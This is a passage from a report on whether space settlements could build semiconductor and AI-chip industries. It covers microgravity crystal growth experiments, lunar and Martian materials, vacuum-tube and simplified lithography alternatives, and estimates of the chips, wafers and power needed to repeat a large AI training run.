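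Real crystals have defects, such as missing atoms, atoms of unwanted elements and dislocations, which are lines along which the atoms are misaligned. Dopants can also be unevenly spread. Any of these flaws can let current leak, slow the electrons or make a device fail early.

Most crystals grow from a melt. On Earth, hot liquid rises and cooler liquid sinks. This convection makes the temperature and the supply of dopant fluctuate at the growing surface, which leaves bands of too much and too little dopant in the crystal. In orbit, the furnace and its contents fall around Earth together, so hot liquid barely rises. Atoms then reach the crystal mostly by diffusion, their random motion, which is slower but much steadier.

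Physicists estimate how strong convection will be from the Grashof number, which compares the buoyancy driving the flow with the viscosity resisting it:

Gr = gβΔTL³ / ν²

g is the strength of gravity, β is how much the liquid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference across it, L is its width and ν is its viscosity divided by its density. The effective gravity in an orbiting furnace can be about a millionth of Earth's. Because the width is cubed, a melt 10 centimetres wide at that gravity has the same Grashof number as a melt 1 millimetre wide on Earth.

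The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity, so the same melt there would match one 5.5 centimetres wide on Earth. On Mars the equivalent width would be about 7 centimetres. A factory on either surface would get very little of the benefit, so the experiments in orbit are a poor guide to what it could grow.

Microgravity also keeps heavy ingredients from sinking to the bottom of a mixture and stops the melt from pressing against its container, which can strain and contaminate a crystal. Surface tension can even hold the melt away from the walls.

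Some flows continue in orbit, though, because surface tension varies with temperature, and the difference can drag liquid along any free surface. Engineers on Earth can also get some of the same benefits by using strong magnetic fields to slow convection in molten semiconductors, or by growing silicon without a crucible using the floating-zone method. An orbital factory has to do better than these methods to be worth its cost.

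The vacuum in orbit matters most for thin films, because gas molecules that land on a film become impurities. Some gas remains a few hundred kilometres up, and spacecraft add more by leaking air and firing thrusters. But a satellite moves several times faster than the gas molecules around it, so a large plate in orbit can sweep them aside and leave a better vacuum behind it.

### Skylab and Apollo-Soyuz

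Skylab, the first American space station, carried an electric furnace that processed three sealed cartridges at a time. Snyder's *Space Processing on Skylab and ASTP* reports that NASA had also planned to grow gallium arsenide, an important semiconductor, but the repair kit for the damaged station took up the storage space.

Harry Wiedemeier of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used the furnace to grow germanium selenide and germanium telluride crystals from vapour. One germanium selenide crystal was 20 millimetres long, according to a NASA caption on Google Arts & Culture. Snyder says it was six times the size of any grown before. The process produced up to ten times more crystal than expected, and Wiedemeier attributed the difference to an inadequate theory of vapour growth.

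*Vapor growth of GeTe single crystals in micro-gravity* compares six Skylab runs with runs on the ground. According to a second caption on Google Arts & Culture, the germanium telluride crystals grown on Earth were needles about 2 millimetres long and plates of about 1 millimetre, with distorted surfaces and hollow shapes. The Skylab crystals had a dull coating, because vapour condensed on them while the furnace slowly cooled.

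Harry Gatos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared Earth-grown and space-grown material more directly. His experiment partly melted a crystal of indium antimonide doped with tellurium and let it solidify again in orbit, so one piece contained both. At 125 times magnification, the dopant was visibly uneven in the Earth-grown part, but no unevenness was visible in the space-grown part. The final report, *Indium antimonide crystal growth experiment M562*, concludes that diffusion alone controlled the growth, which nobody had achieved on Earth. Small ridges formed on the crystal's surface and kept it away from the container.

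An experiment by Hans Walter of the University of Alabama used no container around the melt. One end of an indium antimonide cylinder stayed solid while the other melted into a floating ball, which then froze into an oblong crystal with flat faces and fewer internal flaws.

Astronauts repeated some of this work in 1975 on the joint US-Soviet Apollo-Soyuz mission. *Morphology and transport rates of mixed IV-VI compounds in micro-gravity* (1977) reported that crystals combining Wiedemeier's two germanium compounds were more uniform and had better surfaces than those grown on Earth. The vapour again moved faster than diffusion could explain, possibly because chemical reactions were stirring it. Gatos's team marked the position of the growing surface with electrical pulses. The marks showed that growth took time to settle to a steady rate, much as it did on the ground, so microgravity had removed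 one cause of uneven growth but not all of them.

### The Space Shuttle and the Wake Shield Facility

Later teams flew other compounds on the Space Shuttle and on satellites that returned to Earth. Murakami and colleagues report better gallium antimonide crystals, and lead-tin-telluride with fewer etch pits, the marks acid leaves where dislocations reach the surface.

Chinese researchers came closest to making a chip from a crystal grown in orbit. They grew gallium arsenide on a satellite, brought it back to Earth and made transistors and simple switching circuits from it. *A meta-analysis of semiconductor materials fabricated in microgravity* (Wilkinson, Brewer and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage reporting that the switching circuits outperformed the best that the same laboratory had made from Earth-grown wafers. The laboratory did not compare them with circuits made from the best commercial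 wafers, but the experiment showed that a crystal's advantage could carry over to a finished circuit.

The University of Houston's Wake Shield Facility was a steel disc 3.7 metres across, built to fly behind the Shuttle and grow thin films in the orbital vacuum on its sheltered side. The university's *Demonstrating the Commercial Feasibility of Materials Processing in Low Earth Orbit* puts the cost of getting the first one to orbit at under $15 million. On that flight, in February 1994, hardware problems kept the disc attached to the Shuttle's robotic arm. It flew free in September 1995 and again in November 1996. The facility produced the first semiconductor films grown in the vacuum of space, made of gallium arsenide and aluminium gallium arsenide.

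The designers had expected the pressure behind the disc to be a million times lower than that of the surrounding gas, but it was only about a hundred times lower, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰ torr (normal air pressure is 760 torr). The best vacuum chambers on Earth can match that when idle, but their pressure rises once a process starts releasing gas.

The project's managers described the early films as the purest ever made. *Photoluminescence of GaAs grown by metallorganic molecular beam epitaxy in space ultra-vacuum* (Freundlich and colleagues, 2000) makes a more modest claim about films from the third flight. The light they gave off at low temperature was typical of high-purity gallium arsenide and showed traces of carbon and zinc. A fourth flight was meant to give companies samples to compare with films from their own production lines, but NASA's funding ran out at the end of 1997 and the flight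 never took place.

### Furnaces on the space station

On the International Space Station, researchers had more time and could repeat experiments. In 2002, astronauts there solidified indium antimonide in a small furnace, and the dopant was distributed in closely matching patterns across repeat runs. About a decade later, Japanese researchers used the station to grow silicon-germanium crystals with nearly constant proportions of the two elements, which convection makes hard to achieve on Earth. The crystals were about 10 millimetres across, one-thirtieth the width of a commercial silicon wafer.

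In *Why the U.S. Must Lead the Next Semiconductor Revolution*, Hernandez (2025), who directs the station laboratory's advanced materials programme, calls the station a critical platform for new computing materials. Hernandez links microgravity mainly to quantum computers and other replacements for today's chips.

### How often space-grown crystals were better

Wilkinson and colleagues collected reports on 160 semiconductor crystals grown in orbit between 1973 and 2016. Of the 140 crystals with data on at least one of four measures, 86 per cent improved on at least one.

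| Measure | Crystals with data | Better in space | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 46 | 26 | 57% |
| **Uniformity** | 89 | 74 | 83% |
| **Structure** | 99 | 84 | 85% |
| **Performance** | 41 | 34 | 83% |

Chance alone could account for much of the 86 per cent figure. The average crystal had data on about two measures. If space made no difference, and each result were equally likely to be better or worse, three-quarters of crystals with two independent results would still improve on at least one. The separate figures for uniformity, structure and performance are stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce an improvement in only about half of cases.

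Those figures are also probably too high. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the record may favour positive results, since researchers are more likely to publish successes. They also accepted each team's own definition of an improvement. Only about a quarter of the reports covered performance, which matters most to a buyer. Floating-zone methods did better in space only just over half the time, perhaps because they leave a large free surface where surface tension can drive flows.

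*Microgravity protein crystallization*, a review of similar experiments with proteins, recommends comparing space-grown crystals with the best ever grown in an ordinary laboratory. It argues that this is a stricter test than comparing them with crystals from an identical run on the ground. A chipmaker would make the same comparison before paying for a crystal from orbit.

### ForgeStar-1

Space Forge, a company in Cardiff, Wales, wants to turn this research into a business. Its first satellite, ForgeStar-0, was lost in a launch failure in January 2023, according to nanosats.eu's *ForgeStar-0 Spacecraft*. Its second, ForgeStar-1, reached orbit on a shared SpaceX flight in June 2025. Space Forge announced the launch in *The Forge Awakens* (2025).

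On 31 December 2025, Space Forge reported that ForgeStar-1 had generated plasma (Space Forge, 2025). In this kind of crystal growth, plasma breaks up gas molecules so that their atoms can settle on a seed crystal. The furnace reached 1,000°C, according to SatNews' *Space Forge Ignites Orbital Furnace, Hits 1,000°C Milestone on ForgeStar-1* (2025). Space Forge's *ForgeStar-1* (2026) reports that the satellite had generated plasma more than 100 times by 25 March 2026. The company did these runs to learn how plasma behaves in microgravity under different settings.

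Space Forge has released little technical detail about the plasma, as ISS Tracker's *Space Forge generates plasma for LEO semiconductor material production* noted at the time. The company's updates do not report that ForgeStar-1 grew a crystal, and the satellite could not have brought one back to Earth. Western, the company's chief executive, wrote that it "was never designed to return", and it was to burn up in the atmosphere at the end of its mission.

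Space Forge calls ForgeStar-1 the first free-flying commercial tool for making semiconductors in space. The word "commercial" matters because the publicly funded Wake Shield Facility had flown free and grown actual films 30 years earlier. ForgeStar-1's achievement was running its equipment on a small satellite without a crew or a Shuttle.

Space Forge hopes to grow gallium nitride, silicon carbide, aluminium nitride and diamond. It expects crystals up to 4,000 times purer than those from Earth, according to Payload's *Space Forge Ignites Plasma in Space*, but it has not yet published measurements of its own crystals to support this.

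Space Forge plans to bring small seeds back to Earth and grow larger crystals from them in Wales. This would make good use of scarce return capacity, since one seed could lead to many wafers. A better seed would pass on fewer dislocations to the new crystal, but convection and contamination on Earth could introduce new defects as it grew. The most important thing Space Forge still has to show is probably that enough of the improvement would last.

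That test requires a satellite that can return to Earth. Space Forge raised £22.6 million in May 2025, partly to speed up work on ForgeStar-2. The European Space Agency says it has also provided two million euros for a project that includes returning the first operational ForgeStar vehicle. The company's latest agreement, signed with the Texas A&M University System in August 2026, begins with growing and processing materials on the ground. Semiconductor Today's *Space Forge selects Texas A&M University System as manufacturing base* gives no launch date for ForgeStar-2.

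### Other flights and the problem of getting crystals home

Besxar, a start-up in Washington, DC, is testing a different approach. On 5 July 2026, two of its canisters rode on the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket, which climbed to about 114 kilometres and landed again. The flight lasted about 11 minutes and did not reach orbit. The canisters carried finished wafers and samples, including silicon, gallium arsenide and gallium nitride on sapphire. Besxar was testing whether the canisters could expose their contents to the vacuum of space while keeping contamination out.

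Besxar reports that its engineers found no cracks or warping in the wafers from its first flight, according to Semiconductor Today's *Besxar completes inaugural flight with SpaceX*. One canister had a data-recording fault, and two universities are still analysing their own samples. The company has contracted for 11 more flights but has not yet made any material in space.

Other companies are working on returning cargo to Earth. Varda Space Industries landed a capsule in Utah in February 2024, though its product was a crystallised HIV drug, not a semiconductor. In June 2026, SpaceX launched the first demonstration of Starfall, a re-entry vehicle that can carry microgravity experiments (Jewett (2026), in *SpaceX Launches New Microgravity Lab Demo, Starfall*).

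*CHIPS in Space*, a July 2026 white paper from the Texas A&M University System, identifies regular returns to Earth as one of the main needs. It reports that some companies said they needed a mission every month, not every year. They also need more power, better robots and instruments that can measure a crystal while it grows. They have only a few years to finish experiments on the space station, which is due to retire in the early 2030s.

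The white paper calls microgravity "a proven accelerator for crystalline quality" and repeats the 86 per cent figure without its caveats. Yet it finds that investors want to know exactly how much better the crystals are and what that improvement is worth in a finished product. Much of the earlier work is hard to compare, so Texas A&M plans to develop standard measurements and to collect old data and surviving samples in one place.

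The university has an interest in the field's success, but its programme's stated aim is only to grow better crystals in space for factories on Earth. The programme "does not mean creating a full semiconductor fabrication facility in space".

### How far this is from a processor

The materials Space Forge wants to make are most useful in power supplies and radio equipment. Gallium nitride and silicon carbide can handle high voltages efficiently, and diamond conducts heat very well. AI data centres could use all three to power or cool their processors, which would still be made of silicon.

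Better silicon crystals would not help much either. Manufacturers on Earth already grow silicon with almost no dislocations, in crystals that can weigh over 300 kilograms. Most of the defects that ruin leading processors arise later, when the fab builds the circuits, so chips made on a perfect wafer from orbit would still have most of those defects.

| Stage | Furthest result in space | Still missing for a leading processor |
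|---|---|---|
| **Raw material** | Furnaces used samples and gases from Earth | Local purification to about one foreign atom in a billion |
| **Crystal** | Samples millimetres to centimetres in size | Silicon crystals 300 millimetres across |
| **Wafer** | Besxar carried finished wafers up and back | Sawing, polishing and cleaning |
| **Thin films** | Wake Shield grew gallium arsenide films | Dozens of precisely patterned layers of different materials |
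| **Circuits** | None reported | Lithography, etching, doping and wiring |
| **Finished processor** | None reported | Testing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging |

Microgravity would make some of the missing steps harder. Fabs rinse wafers with large amounts of water and spin liquid photoresist across them. In orbit, water does not drain and bubbles do not rise out of a liquid, so engineers would have to redesign much of this equipment. A settlement would probably build its fab on the Moon, Mars or a rotating station, where it would have some gravity but lose much of the advantage in growing crystals.

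The vacuum of orbit would also be of limited use. Many chipmaking machines need a vacuum with carefully controlled gases in it, but their seals and pumps already provide this on Earth. Opening a machine to space might save some pumping, but a settlement would still need the mirrors, lasers and masks.

ForgeStar-1 depended on Earth for its supplies as well as its equipment. According to Ex Terra's *UK Space Supply Chain Strength Demonstrated in ForgeStar-1 Mission*, its plasma ran on gas from a pressurised tank made by the British company TISICS. A larger orbital crystal factory on the same model would import its gas, seed crystals and spare parts from Earth and send its product back, so it would eventually have to stop if Earth cut off those supplies.

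Such a factory could still give a settlement some bargaining power. If chipmakers on Earth came to depend on crystals that could only be grown in orbit, an embargo would hurt both sides. Space Forge's plan would limit that power, because a chipmaker that could grow many crystals from each seed would need few deliveries and could store years' worth of seeds.

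## Could a settlement make useful AI chips from local materials and simpler tools?

The Moon's surface is about 20 per cent silicon by weight, according to *Lunar Resources* (2014), and the soil of Mars contains about as much. A settlement could in principle use older manufacturing methods to turn that silicon into enough chips to repeat a frontier training run from 2025. But it would need a fab of commercial size, and frontier AI would have advanced by the time the settlement had built one.

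### What the ground contains

Lunar rock is mostly oxygen and silicon, with large amounts of aluminium, iron, calcium and magnesium. It has much less of the light elements that chemical plants depend on. The lunar figures below, in parts per million (ppm), are averages for regolith from *My Dastardly Plan to Colonise the Universe* by Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University who studies self-replicating machines.

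| Element | Use in chipmaking | Moon | Mars | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Silicon** | Wafers | About 20% | About 20% of the soil | Common in stony asteroids |
| **Aluminium** | Wiring in older chips | Common, especially in the highlands | Common | Present in stony asteroids |
| **Hydrogen** | Purifying silicon, water for rinsing | 46 ppm, plus polar ice | Widespread ice | Water-bearing minerals in carbon-rich asteroids |
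| **Carbon** | Photoresist and solvents | 124 ppm | 95% of the air is carbon dioxide | A few per cent in carbon-rich asteroids |
| **Nitrogen** | Insulating films | 81 ppm | Nearly 3% of the air | Small amounts in carbon-rich asteroids |
| **Fluorine and chlorine** | Etching, purifying silicon | 68 and 44 ppm | Chlorine common in the soil, fluorine in places | Traces |
| **Phosphorus** | Doping | Concentrated in parts of the near side | Common in rocks | Traces |
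| **Copper** | Wiring in newer chips | Scarce | Uncommon | Traces |

The finished chip contains very little of the scarce elements. A heavy dose of phosphorus for a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 36 micrograms, so a kilogram would dope more than 20 million wafers if none were wasted. The chemicals that a fab uses up weigh far more. A settlement could recycle some of them, but it would have to replace any losses with imports or by processing a great deal of regolith.

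The useful lunar sites are also far apart. Ellery estimates that the soil in permanently shadowed polar craters is about 5.6 per cent water, while the best phosphorus deposits lie around Oceanus Procellarum, a dark plain roughly a thousand kilometres or more from the polar ice. Asteroids hold carbon, water, nickel and cobalt, but Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers them poor sites for factories because each has only some of the necessary materials and heavy equipment is hard to operate where gravity is thousands of times weaker than on Earth. Ellery would put the factory on the Moon and land asteroid material there.

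### From moondust to solar cells

The rocket company Blue Origin has developed a process called Blue Alchemist for making solar cells on the Moon. A reactor melts regolith and passes an electric current through it, which releases oxygen and extracts iron, then silicon, then aluminium. *Blue Alchemist Technology Powers Our Lunar Future* (2023) reported that the company had been making solar cells and wire from simulated regolith since 2021, and that its silicon was more than 99.999 per cent pure.

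Blue Origin also made cover glass from the by-products. The company says the glass should let solar cells on the Moon last more than ten years, rather than only days. Its announcement does not include the cells' efficiency.

NASA has contributed $34.7 million to Blue Origin's Blue Alchemist project, according to *From moondust to moon colonies* (Marks, 2026). The project passed its critical design review in 2025. The next step, according to Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure*, is an autonomous demonstration in simulated lunar conditions in 2026. Engineers will feed simulated regolith into machines inside huge vacuum chambers and expect them to produce finished solar cells. Blue Origin has not yet announced a result.

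Other teams prefer simpler cells. *FarView* (2024), a plan for a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon, would evaporate silicon onto glass made from melted regolith. Researchers have produced such cells in a vacuum chamber on Earth. They are less efficient than ordinary ones, but a lunar factory could make up for that by covering more ground with them. Ellery doubts that silicon cells are worth the trouble, and in *Power on the Moon using ISRU* proposes using lenses to focus sunlight on vacuum tubes that turn heat into electricity.

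Making solar cells would be little evidence that a settlement could make chips. A solar cell is essentially one large electrical junction and can work even if it is made of many small crystals, whereas a processor has billions of transistors in a single crystal. Silicon that is 99.999 per cent pure can contain ten foreign atoms in every million, so it could be 10,000 times too impure for chips.

One way to purify it further is to melt a narrow band of a silicon rod and move that band slowly from one end to the other. Most impurities prefer to stay in the liquid and travel to the end of the rod, where workers can cut them off. How well this works depends on the segregation coefficient k, the fraction of an impurity that enters the solid as the silicon freezes. At best, n passes reduce the concentration from C₀ to

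C = C₀ × kⁿ

If each impurity started at ten parts per million, reducing it to below one part per billion would take one pass for iron (k of about 0.00001), two for aluminium (about 0.002), nine for phosphorus (0.35) and more than 40 for boron (0.8).

Phosphorus also evaporates from molten silicon in a vacuum, which would help on the Moon, but boron does not. Chemical plants on Earth remove boron by distilling trichlorosilane, and Ellery thinks this would work on the Moon with recycled acid. Five tonnes of silicon, roughly enough for 20,000 wafers after sawing and breakage, would combine with about 19 tonnes of chlorine in the plant. If the plant lost 1 per cent of the chlorine, the settlement would have to replace 190 kilograms. It could import 310 kilograms of salt or extract the chlorine from about 3,800 cubic metres of regolith.

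### Ellery's case against lunar transistors

Ellery considers it feasible to purify silicon on the Moon, grow crystals from it and dope them with local aluminium, but not to make transistors there. Ellery argues from the rule that a lunar industry should use local materials and import only what it can recycle. Lithography breaks this rule because it uses photoresists, adhesives, and many acids and other etchants, many of them based on elements that the Moon lacks. It also requires tightly controlled conditions and extremely expensive factories, and the finished chips are sensitive to radiation and to the Moon's extremes of temperature.

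Ellery instead proposes vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. In a vacuum tube, a hot tungsten cathode releases electrons, nickel electrodes control and collect them, and a glass bulb keeps out the air. A settlement could make the glass from lunar rock and get the metals from meteorites. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and describes a computer in which a magnetic memory sends instructions to a 3D printer, which prints the circuits for each task.

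The rule about local materials has a political purpose. In *Lunar Demandite* (2022), Ellery argues that settlers must be nearly self-sufficient before they can govern themselves, so they should end their dependence on Earth as early as possible. But the rule is a choice, and Ellery already makes an exception for imported salt. A settlement that also allowed small imports of photoresist would no longer have to rule out transistors.

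Those imports would be light. Coating a wafer once takes perhaps 2 millilitres of photoresist, so 20,000 wafers with 40 patterned layers each would use about 1.6 tonnes. But most photoresists keep for only about a year, so a settlement could not stockpile a ten-year supply as it could with GPUs.

Although carbon is scarce on the Moon, a settlement could get enough for 1.6 tonnes of resist from about 5,000 cubic metres of regolith, a pit 50 metres square and 2 metres deep. This assumes that heating regolith to 700°C releases 90 per cent of its volatile elements, as Ellery estimates. By Ellery's figures, a cubic metre of regolith also contains 133 grams of nitrogen, enough to coat about 15,000 wafers with a 100-nanometre film of silicon nitride, a common insulator in chips, if none were lost. Yet Ellery rules out silicon nitride as impossible to source on the Moon.

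Tubes also have a supply problem, because they need tungsten and the lunar highlands contain only about 0.3 parts per million of it, hundreds of times less than the amount of carbon there. Ellery proposes getting it from nickel-iron meteorites buried in craters, but acknowledges that nobody knows where these deposits are or how large they might be. Radiation is a weaker objection to chips than Ellery suggests, because a few metres of regolith would stop most of it.

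The argument from complexity is much stronger. Even with enough carbon for photoresist, a settlement would need a chemical plant that could turn it into photoresist of the required purity, and a fab needs dozens of such products. An early lunar settlement would have none of the plants to make them. Ellery is therefore probably right about a first generation of lunar industry, though more because of the size of the supply chain than the composition of the rock. The chemistry would be easier on Mars, where the air supplies carbon and nitrogen and the soil supplies chlorine, but the supply chain would be just as long.

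Very simple transistors don't need most of that chain. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his family's garage, using second-hand equipment and wafers he had bought. A settlement could probably do the same with imported wafers and chemicals, but an H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors.

### How fast vacuum tubes could compute

Digital computers made of tubes were very slow by modern standards. The American ENIAC of 1945 had over 17,000 tubes, filled a large room and could do about 5,000 additions a second. One of the largest tube computers ever built, the US Air Force's AN/FSQ-7 of the late 1950s, used about 50,000 tubes and carried out 75,000 instructions a second. An H100 does more than 13 billion times as many operations a second.

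Ellery proposes analogue neural circuits instead. Each input is a voltage applied to a resistor, whose value represents a weight. The resulting currents add together at an amplifier, so the circuit does all its multiplications and additions at once. Ellery's group built artificial neurons this way, using four modern amplifiers in each rather than vacuum tubes. Two of these neurons were enough to steer a small rover around obstacles.

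Matching one H100 with vacuum tubes would take about 400 million tubes and 1.2 gigawatts, which is more power than the computing hardware draws at New Carlisle, the world's largest AI data centre. This rough estimate is based on the Philbrick K2-W, a commercial amplifier from the 1950s that used two tubes and about 6 watts and could follow signals of up to roughly 100,000 cycles a second. An artificial neuron built from four K2-Ws would draw about 24 watts. If it had 100 inputs and updated 100,000 times a second, it would perform 20 million operations a second, so matching the H100 would take 50 million neurons.

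Neurons with more inputs would do more computation per tube, but electrical noise would make their sums less accurate. A model with a trillion weights would also need a trillion resistors, which would cover a square kilometre at one square millimetre each. Ellery cites an analysis in which a neural circuit's size grows only logarithmically with the size of its task. That may help with control problems, but a large language model would still need hardware for every weight.

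Training would be harder still, because the resistors would have to change value. When Ellery's group simulated a circuit that adjusted its own weights, the weights failed to update, and the group switched to adjustable resistors called potentiometers.

Vacuum tubes could still be useful for simple machines. Ellery points to ALVINN, an early neural network that steered a vehicle using a hidden layer of only five neurons. A settlement that had lost its chip supply might use tube circuits of that size to keep pumps and basic rovers working.

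In 2012, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and in South Korea reported a much smaller vacuum device, a "vacuum-channel transistor" that could in theory operate at 460 billion cycles a second. But they made it with the same lithography and etching as ordinary chips, so a settlement would still need a fab to produce it.

### Simpler ways to print a chip

The easiest way to simplify a fab is to make older chips. The 28 nm node needs no EUV machine. At 180 nm, the leading node around 1999, manufacturers could still wire chips with aluminium instead of copper, and they used much simpler lithography machines.

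A settlement could also do without masks by drawing each circuit directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons. Laboratories use this method to make features finer than those on most commercial chips. Its weakness is speed, because a single beam has to trace the whole pattern. The time for one layer is at least

t = D × A / I

where D is the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area, A is the area to expose and I is the beam current. A fairly sensitive resist needs about 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. If the pattern covers half of a 300-millimetre wafer, or about 350 square centimetres, a fine beam of 10 nanoamperes takes 12 days. A chip with 40 such layers would take 16 months, while ASML's flagship DUV machine exposes 330 wafers an hour.

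A stronger beam would be faster, but electrons repel one another, so packing more of them together blurs the pattern. A more sensitive resist would also be faster because it needs fewer electrons, but random variation in where they land then makes the edges ragged. A settlement could make PMMA, an acrylic resist, from carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, but PMMA typically needs several times the dose, so writing each layer would take months.

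The Dutch company Mapper Lithography tried to solve this with 65,000 parallel beams. Its machine was meant to write one wafer layer an hour at the 28 nm node. The company went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. Direct writing is therefore better suited to making masks or small numbers of special chips than to making enough chips for a data centre.

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has taken another approach with its "minimal fab". Each machine is about 30 centimetres wide and processes a single 12.5-millimetre wafer at a time. The wafers move between machines in sealed capsules, so the factory needs no clean room. Such a factory would suit a settlement with little space or cargo capacity.

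The minimal fab's output would be tiny, though. Its optical system prints features about half a micrometre wide, so each wafer has room for one or two million transistors, about as many as a desktop processor of the early 1990s. Its developers aim for each machine to process a wafer in about a minute. A complete line running at that speed all year would make half a million chips, which together would have about as many transistors as ten H100s. The line could supply chips for a settlement's robots and machinery, but not for its AI.

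A settlement could make circuit boards with even simpler methods. Electronic Specifier's *Moon dust electronics* describes a project to make conductive ink from the metal left over when a reactor removes oxygen from regolith. Such ink could form the connections between chips, but not the chips themselves.

### Vacuum, low gravity and dust

The lunar vacuum would help most with depositing thin films and with using electron beams, which scatter in air. A lunar fab could also use less of the pure nitrogen that fabs on Earth need to keep oxygen and moisture away from wafers. But photoresist and rinsing water would boil away in a vacuum, so wafers would have to move repeatedly between pressurised rooms and rooms open to the vacuum.

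In *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy*, Nayak (2024), of the US military's research agency DARPA, suggests that the Moon's gravity might be a good compromise for making silicon wafers, strong enough for liquids to flow normally but weak enough to allow wafers more than 400 millimetres across. Several planned regolith plants would also run at about the temperature at which silicon crystals grow, so the two processes might share equipment. Nayak presents all this as a hypothesis and lists the growth rate and the number of defects among the open questions. Wafers that large would be of little use to a settlement, because the machines it could buy from Earth take wafers of 300 millimetres or less.

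A NASA-led project is studying whether weightlessness could eliminate a step in chip manufacturing. Its researchers think films could be thinner without gravity, so chipmakers might not need to etch the trenches that hold a chip's metal contacts, according to Arizona State University's *Taking semiconductor manufacturing to new heights* (2023). Any benefit would be greatest in orbit and smaller on the Moon or Mars.

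Dust would be a constant danger. A grain of lunar dust one micrometre across could cover about ten transistors on a 28 nm chip, and the grains are often electrically charged. They fall quickly because there is no air to keep them floating. But a fab in a vacuum would need another way to remove them, since clean rooms on Earth sweep particles away with moving air. Martian air is thick enough to carry dust but too thin for people or ordinary clean rooms, so a fab there would have to be sealed and pressurised.

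### Repeating the Grok 4 run on older chips

Suppose a settlement managed to build a working fab for older chips and wanted to repeat the Grok 4 training run, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies on Earth avoid very long runs because better chips and algorithms soon overtake them, a trade-off that Epoch AI has modelled. A settlement under embargo would have less reason to hurry, so this estimate allows a year. The chips would need to average 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. If they achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, their combined peak would have to be about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

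The table compares four chips. Nvidia's M40 was a leading processor for training in 2015. Google's first TPU, also from 2015, could run models but not train them, but it shows what a specialised design can do at 28 nm. The calculation uses the TPU's speed for 16-bit numbers, a quarter of its top speed. The power figures include an extra 50 per cent for networking, power conversion and cooling, and the wafer figures assume that half of all chips work.

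| Chip | Process node | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips needed | Average power | Energy over the year | Processor wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia M40** | 28 nm | 6.8 | 5.8 million | 2,170 MW | 19 TWh | 130,000 |
| **Design like Google's first TPU** | 28 nm | 23 | 1.7 million | 190 MW | 1.7 TWh | 19,000 |
| **Google TPU v3** | 16 nm | 123 | 320,000 | 220 MW | 1.9 TWh | 8,600 |
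| **Nvidia H100** | 4 nm | 989 | 40,000 | 42 MW | 0.37 TWh | 1,300 |

An H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and an M40 performs about 27 billion. Only part of this fiftyfold difference comes from smaller transistors. The M40 was a general graphics chip without the H100's circuits for multiplying matrices, and the TPU design needs less than a tenth of the M40's power at the same node. A settlement with an old production line could therefore make much more efficient chips by using modern designs, which Earth could send by radio.

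The TPU figures are optimistic. The original TPU worked only with whole numbers and had slow memory, and a version that could train models would be larger and use more power. Reaching 40 per cent of peak speed would also be difficult with so many chips, since each would have less work to do between exchanges of data. If 3 in every 100 chips failed or needed a restart each year, as in Meta's newer run, one would do so about every ten minutes.

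Power would be manageable. Ellery estimates that a solar array 100 metres on each side would produce 2 megawatts at 15 per cent efficiency, so 190 megawatts would take about one square kilometre in constant sunlight. Over most of the Moon, where night lasts two weeks, the settlement would need either energy storage and at least twice that area, or two years for the run. The M40s would need 11 square kilometres even in constant sunlight. If Blue Alchemist or a similar system worked, the settlement could make the panels itself.

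Older processors can also use slower memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* describes how memory has improved more slowly than computing speed, a trend known as the memory wall. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough. An M40 can do only about 24, and it uses ordinary memory chips. By building slower processors, a settlement could do without HBM, the component that has held back China's AI chips.

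The settlement would still need a lot of memory. The 40,000 H100s have 3.2 million gigabytes in total. If the older fleet needed the same amount, and a wafer of memory from the 28 nm era yielded about 250 gigabytes after losses, the settlement would have to make another 13,000 wafers. This memory also requires its own production process. A processor line can make another type of memory without extra steps, but that type takes up so much space that the same amount would fill nearly 200,000 wafers.

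The TPU design would require about 32,000 wafers in total. TSMC's first Arizona fab, as originally planned, could process that many in seven weeks. Patterning 40 layers on each wafer would take one of ASML's flagship machines five or six months, or about 150 of Mapper's machines a year. With single electron beams, the settlement would need over 40,000 machines. Wafer output would therefore be the main limit for a settlement using simple tools. If it imported a good DUV machine, the main limits would be the rest of the fab and spare parts from Earth.

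A settlement that repeated the Grok 4 run would still be behind the frontier. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since July 2025, they now take about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did. Matching them with the same design would take around 320,000 wafers and 1.9 gigawatts, and five times as much a year later.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in the memory of 84 M40s, which would together draw about 30 kilowatts. The settlement could make them from two wafers of processors and four of memory, then load a model sent from Earth. The model would run slowly, since the 84 M40s together have less computing power than one H100, but the settlement could still run it under an embargo on chips. While deliveries continued, ordering H100s would be a much better way to get more AI. The 40,000 needed for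 the Grok 4 training run weigh 48 tonnes as cards, about half a Starship load.

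## How long would it take to build a chip industry off Earth?

The shortest published estimates are about ten years from when the first machines land on the Moon, and some publications give no date. The short estimates come from models that represent a chip plant as a mass of equipment for robots to copy. The longer estimates include the time engineers would need to get each process working and keep it working without deliveries from Earth. For the most advanced chips, the industry's history on Earth supports the longer estimates.

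### NASA's self-copying factory

Most of the models start from a seed factory, a first set of machines sent from Earth to make further machines from local material. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, promoted the idea in 1979. A NASA working group had estimated that an ordinary factory with 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, while one that first built copies of itself would take less than 20. According to Freitas and Merkle, Frosch said engineers could develop such a self-copying factory in "a decade or so".

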